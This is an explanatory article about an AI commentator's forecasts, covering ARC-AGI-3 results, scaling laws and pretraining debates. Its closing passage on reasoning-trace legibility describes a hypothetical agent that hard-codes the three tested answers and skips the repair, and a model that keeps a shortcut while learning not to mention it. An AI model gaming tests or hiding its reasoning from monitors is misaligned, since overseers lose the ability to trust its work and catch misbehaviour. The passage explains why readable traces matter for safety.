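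In the setup with preserved reasoning, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so the squared penalty no longer held down its score. The author had predicted in March that a breakthrough in continual learning would come "in a year or so" and that the Foundation would take credit for detecting it. Six months later ARC Prize called Astra a step change, but it cited the model's compact notes and symbolic models of each game, and said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

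By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Smaller models still did badly. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous set of puzzles, but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

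## Its views on scaling, AGI timelines and safety

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from under 1% to 100% in eight months. Anyone who forecasts AI progress has to guess whether jumps like that will continue, and many forecasters start from scaling laws. A scaling law is a measured regularity linking a model's error to its size, data and training computation. *Wall of scaling* (2025) gives the usual form for computation alone:

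L(C) = A / C^α + E

L is the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, and C is the computation spent on pretraining. Researchers find A, α and E by fitting the curve to models they have already trained. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation, and α controls how quickly the rest shrinks as C grows.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.1. Ten times the computation then leaves 79% of the removable error, a hundred times leaves 63%, and a thousand times leaves 50%. Each step costs ten times as much as the one before and removes less error. A laboratory could reasonably decide that the next step isn't worth the money even though the law still holds. This is one way to understand the "soft wall" people discussed in 2025. If the law failed, the error of new models would stop following the curve, which would be much worse for the laboratories.

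Loss is also only a proxy for what users want. A 20% reduction in text-prediction error could help a programmer a lot or very little, so *Wall of scaling* and some other work fit the same kind of curve to practical tasks.

### Was pretraining running out?

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts that headlines declared scaling dead in late 2024, after reports that companies were getting too little from bigger pretraining runs. In a passage that Willison (2024) posted that December, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said this was true only in the narrow sense that larger models were improving less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had. He argued that developers could now also scale the computation a model uses after training, and that the overall curve had, if anything, steepened.

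That same month @scaling01 posted a reading of the charts for Meta's Byte Latent Transformer, a model that takes in text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters, and groups them as it goes instead of using a fixed tokenizer. The charts plot error against training computation. The slope of each line matters as well as its height, since a design that loses in small training runs can overtake its rival in large ones. Little is recorded of what @scaling01 concluded, so the post shows an interest in scaling curves but not a position on whether scaling had hit a wall.

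GPT-4.5 followed in February 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) called it the company's largest model and a step forward in scaling up both pretraining and post-training. It was supposed to be better at recognizing patterns and drawing connections without reasoning steps. Many people found it disappointing, and Transformer reports that this seemed to confirm the headlines. The author wrote a thread about the model that month, but there is again little record of what it concluded. The complaint in AINews is unattributed, so it can't be taken as the author's view.

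The disappointment with GPT-4.5 was weaker evidence of a wall than it seemed. The model took roughly ten times the training computation of GPT-4. With α at 0.1, a scaling law that still held would have predicted about 21% less removable error. A person chatting with the model would notice its price and speed, but might hardly notice that improvement.

OpenAI then changed course. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), GPT-5 was probably the first GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, because OpenAI focused on scaling post-training on a smaller model. SemiAnalysis' *The Coding Assistant Breakdown* calls GPT-5.5 (April 2026) the first real increase in pretraining since the "failed" GPT-4.5, though it jokingly excludes a model called Garlic, so what counts is debatable. It also says that the 100,000-chip cluster OpenAI and Nvidia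 advertised for GPT-5.5 was used only for post-training.

This makes a rough comparison possible. OpenAI's "Pro" models appear on the capability index from Epoch AI both before and after the new pretraining run:

| Model | Release | Index score | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
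| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |

OpenAI gained 8.3 points in the five months from GPT-5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, or about 1.7 a month, apparently without a major increase in pretraining. GPT-5.5 Pro added 3.2 points in seven weeks, or about 2 a month. The new pretraining run may have helped a little, but the ranges for the last two models overlap, and OpenAI will have improved the post-training as well. The table is better evidence that progress could continue without bigger pretraining than of how much bigger pretraining adds.

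Post-training and test-time compute also have diminishing returns. OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 show scores on AIME, a school mathematics competition, rising from about 26% to 88% as the company increased reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) 10,000-fold. That is about 15 points for each tenfold increase. These increases were affordable while the starting amount was small, but a laboratory can't multiply its spending by 10,000 many times.

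The author's closest dated statement on test-time compute is the criticism of Apple's puzzles in June 2025. There, the author objects to one piece of evidence against test-time compute but doesn't forecast how far the approach will go. There seems to be no dated post in which the author says whether pretraining has hit a wall.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The author has made forecasts for both years, but they are known mostly second-hand and without their exact wording. One forecast for 2025 was that a laboratory would declare it had achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most intellectual work. The forecast required only an announcement, and a company could declare AGI with a mediocre system or stay silent about an excellent one for legal or commercial reasons. The author later reviewed the 2025 forecasts in public and marked this one as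 a miss.

The journalist Kevin Roose made nearly the same forecast with a later deadline. He expected one or more companies to claim AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 but possibly in 2025. *2025 in AI predictions*, part of a yearly collection by Taylor, includes his forecast and scores others whose deadlines have passed. Of the twelve forecasts about 2025 that Taylor scored, nine overestimated progress. One was that AI would replace half of all white-collar jobs within about six months. Another was that a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test across many disciplines, by the end of the year. The best score Taylor found was 37.2%. The one fully correct forecast came from Gary Marcus, who had predicted that AI would fail at most of a list of tasks.

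@scaling01's AGI forecast fits that pattern but isn't in Taylor's sample. Taylor also warns of a selection effect, since people who expect impressive things soon are more likely to publish near-term forecasts. One of the forecasts she marked as false underestimated AI progress. In 2023, Taylor herself expected models to keep failing at a kind of word puzzle that people find easy, but reasoning models proved her wrong.

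The author also admitted that a forecast about ARC-AGI-2, the set of visual puzzles that came before ARC-AGI-3, had failed, in a post that said "Lisan failed". The second-hand account gives neither the predicted score nor the deadline, so it isn't clear whether the forecast was too high or too low. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* set a target of 85% and argued that scale alone wouldn't be enough, because language models had grown 50,000-fold while scores on the first ARC-AGI barely moved. The missing details matter because scores on ARC-AGI-2 then rose quickly. The best score was about 54% at the start of 2026, and GPT-5.5 had reached 85.0% by 23 April, according to There's AI For That's *ARC-AGI-2*. A forecast of 80% by the end of 2025 would have been far too high at the deadline, but the best score passed 80% less than four months later.

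GPT-5.5's result doesn't show that ARC Prize was wrong about scale. GPT-5.4 Pro, which came before the new pretraining run, already scored 83.3%. Most of the rise since January must have come from something other than that run, probably better post-training and more test-time compute. ARC Prize was also asking for efficiency, which the percentage of puzzles solved doesn't measure.

In January 2026 the author posted a broader set of forecasts, on AGI in coding and mathematics, systems of several cooperating agents, the saturation of benchmarks and the prospects of particular laboratories. "AGI in coding and mathematics" is an odd phrase, because the "general" in AGI normally means that a system isn't confined to two subjects. It may just mean a system as good as a strong programmer or mathematician. Taylor's collection shows how far such definitions can differ:

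- The programmer Victor Taelin defined AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs, as competently as he does. He bet that his company would have it by the end of 2025, and Taylor marks this as false.
- David Patterson defined it as AI capable of doing all jobs and gave "zero chance" that it would fail to arrive by the end of 2026.
- Andrew Critch required a system that could replace people in most jobs, weighted by power, for less than a human costs. He put the chance at 75% by the end of 2028.

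A system could satisfy Taelin's definition and still fall far short of Patterson's. Without the author's own criterion, readers can check only whether events moved in the direction the author expected.

AI systems did improve in mathematics and software. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that several scored a perfect 42 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2026. A year earlier, the best models had won gold but all failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest. In software, a forecaster wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that she had found her predictions of 14 January "much too conservative" within weeks. She based this on tests by METR, where she now works, that rate tasks by how long they would take a human expert. Benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-3, also saturated quickly. The forecast about cooperating agents is the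 hardest to judge, because people can use such systems widely even if they are no better than a single agent.

Forecasters who leaned towards fast progress did badly in 2025 and rather well in 2026, at least in subjects where a computer can check the answer. The author may deserve credit for January's forecasts, but the same enthusiasm would have produced both the missed AGI forecast and the later successes. Separating skill from enthusiasm would require the full lists of forecasts with their probabilities. A commenter under Taylor's review suggested a program that would collect forecasts from about a hundred prominent AI accounts and score them automatically. This would be especially useful for @scaling01, because benchmark numbers are easy to check.

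*Hurtling through 2026* gives an example of a precise forecast. Its criteria for the year included a text adventure, made from a single paragraph of instructions, with ten hours of play as good as the well-known text adventure *Counterfeit Monkey*. Two AI models she consulted in mid-2026 agreed that this hadn't happened yet. Whether a game is "as good" is still a matter of taste, but the forecast names a specific game for comparison.

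Five more forecasts, about the industry, may come from the account: OpenAI would flourish, Anthropic would stay profitable, Google wouldn't catch up with either, no Chinese company could match them yet, and the most capable models would become a luxury. TraeAI's *Lisan al Gaib*, a page of machine-written summaries, lists a May 2026 reply in which Julien Chaumond, a co-founder of the model-sharing company Hugging Face, accepted only three of the five. TraeAI files the reply under Lisan al Gaib's name without naming who wrote the original post. The forecast about luxury had some support at the time because GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4. The one about Google looks weaker now that Gemini 4 Carbon has scored above Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3, although that is only one benchmark.

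### Acceleration, safety and regulation

The record is too thin to call the author an accelerationist, meaning someone who wants AI development to go faster and generally opposes rules that would slow it down. The account follows every model launch and forecasts rapid progress, which can easily look accelerationist, but no dated post clearly welcomes faster development or objects to particular regulations. None calls for a pause or stricter rules either.

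The forecasts can't replace such posts, because people who expect AGI soon disagree about whether it would be good. In Taylor's collection, David Krueger expects "real AI" in about five years and thinks it will probably lead to human extinction. Others who give similar dates expect it to cure diseases. The persona doesn't settle the question either. The account's GitHub profile includes the phrase "lead them to paradise", which could be read as a promise about technology, but in the film *Dune: Part Two* the line sends an army off to a holy war.

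The author comes closest to commenting on safety in a joke from October 2026, calling the reasoning traces of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol "totally legible". Reasoning traces are the text of a model's intermediate steps, and the joke presumably means that these were hard to read.

Readable traces matter because they give people a chance to catch bad behavior early. Suppose an agent asked to repair a program writes in its trace that the tests check only three inputs, so it will store those three answers and skip the repair. A person or a second model reading the trace can stop the agent before anyone relies on the work, but may miss the plan if it is written in private shorthand or a mix of languages. Developers mostly reward models for correct final answers, which does little to keep their traces readable.

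A legible trace can still leave out what decided the model's answer. Punishing suspicious steps during training can make this worse, because the model may keep taking a shortcut but learn not to mention it. The joke touches on a real concern of safety researchers, but an accelerationist annoyed by unreadable output could also have made it.
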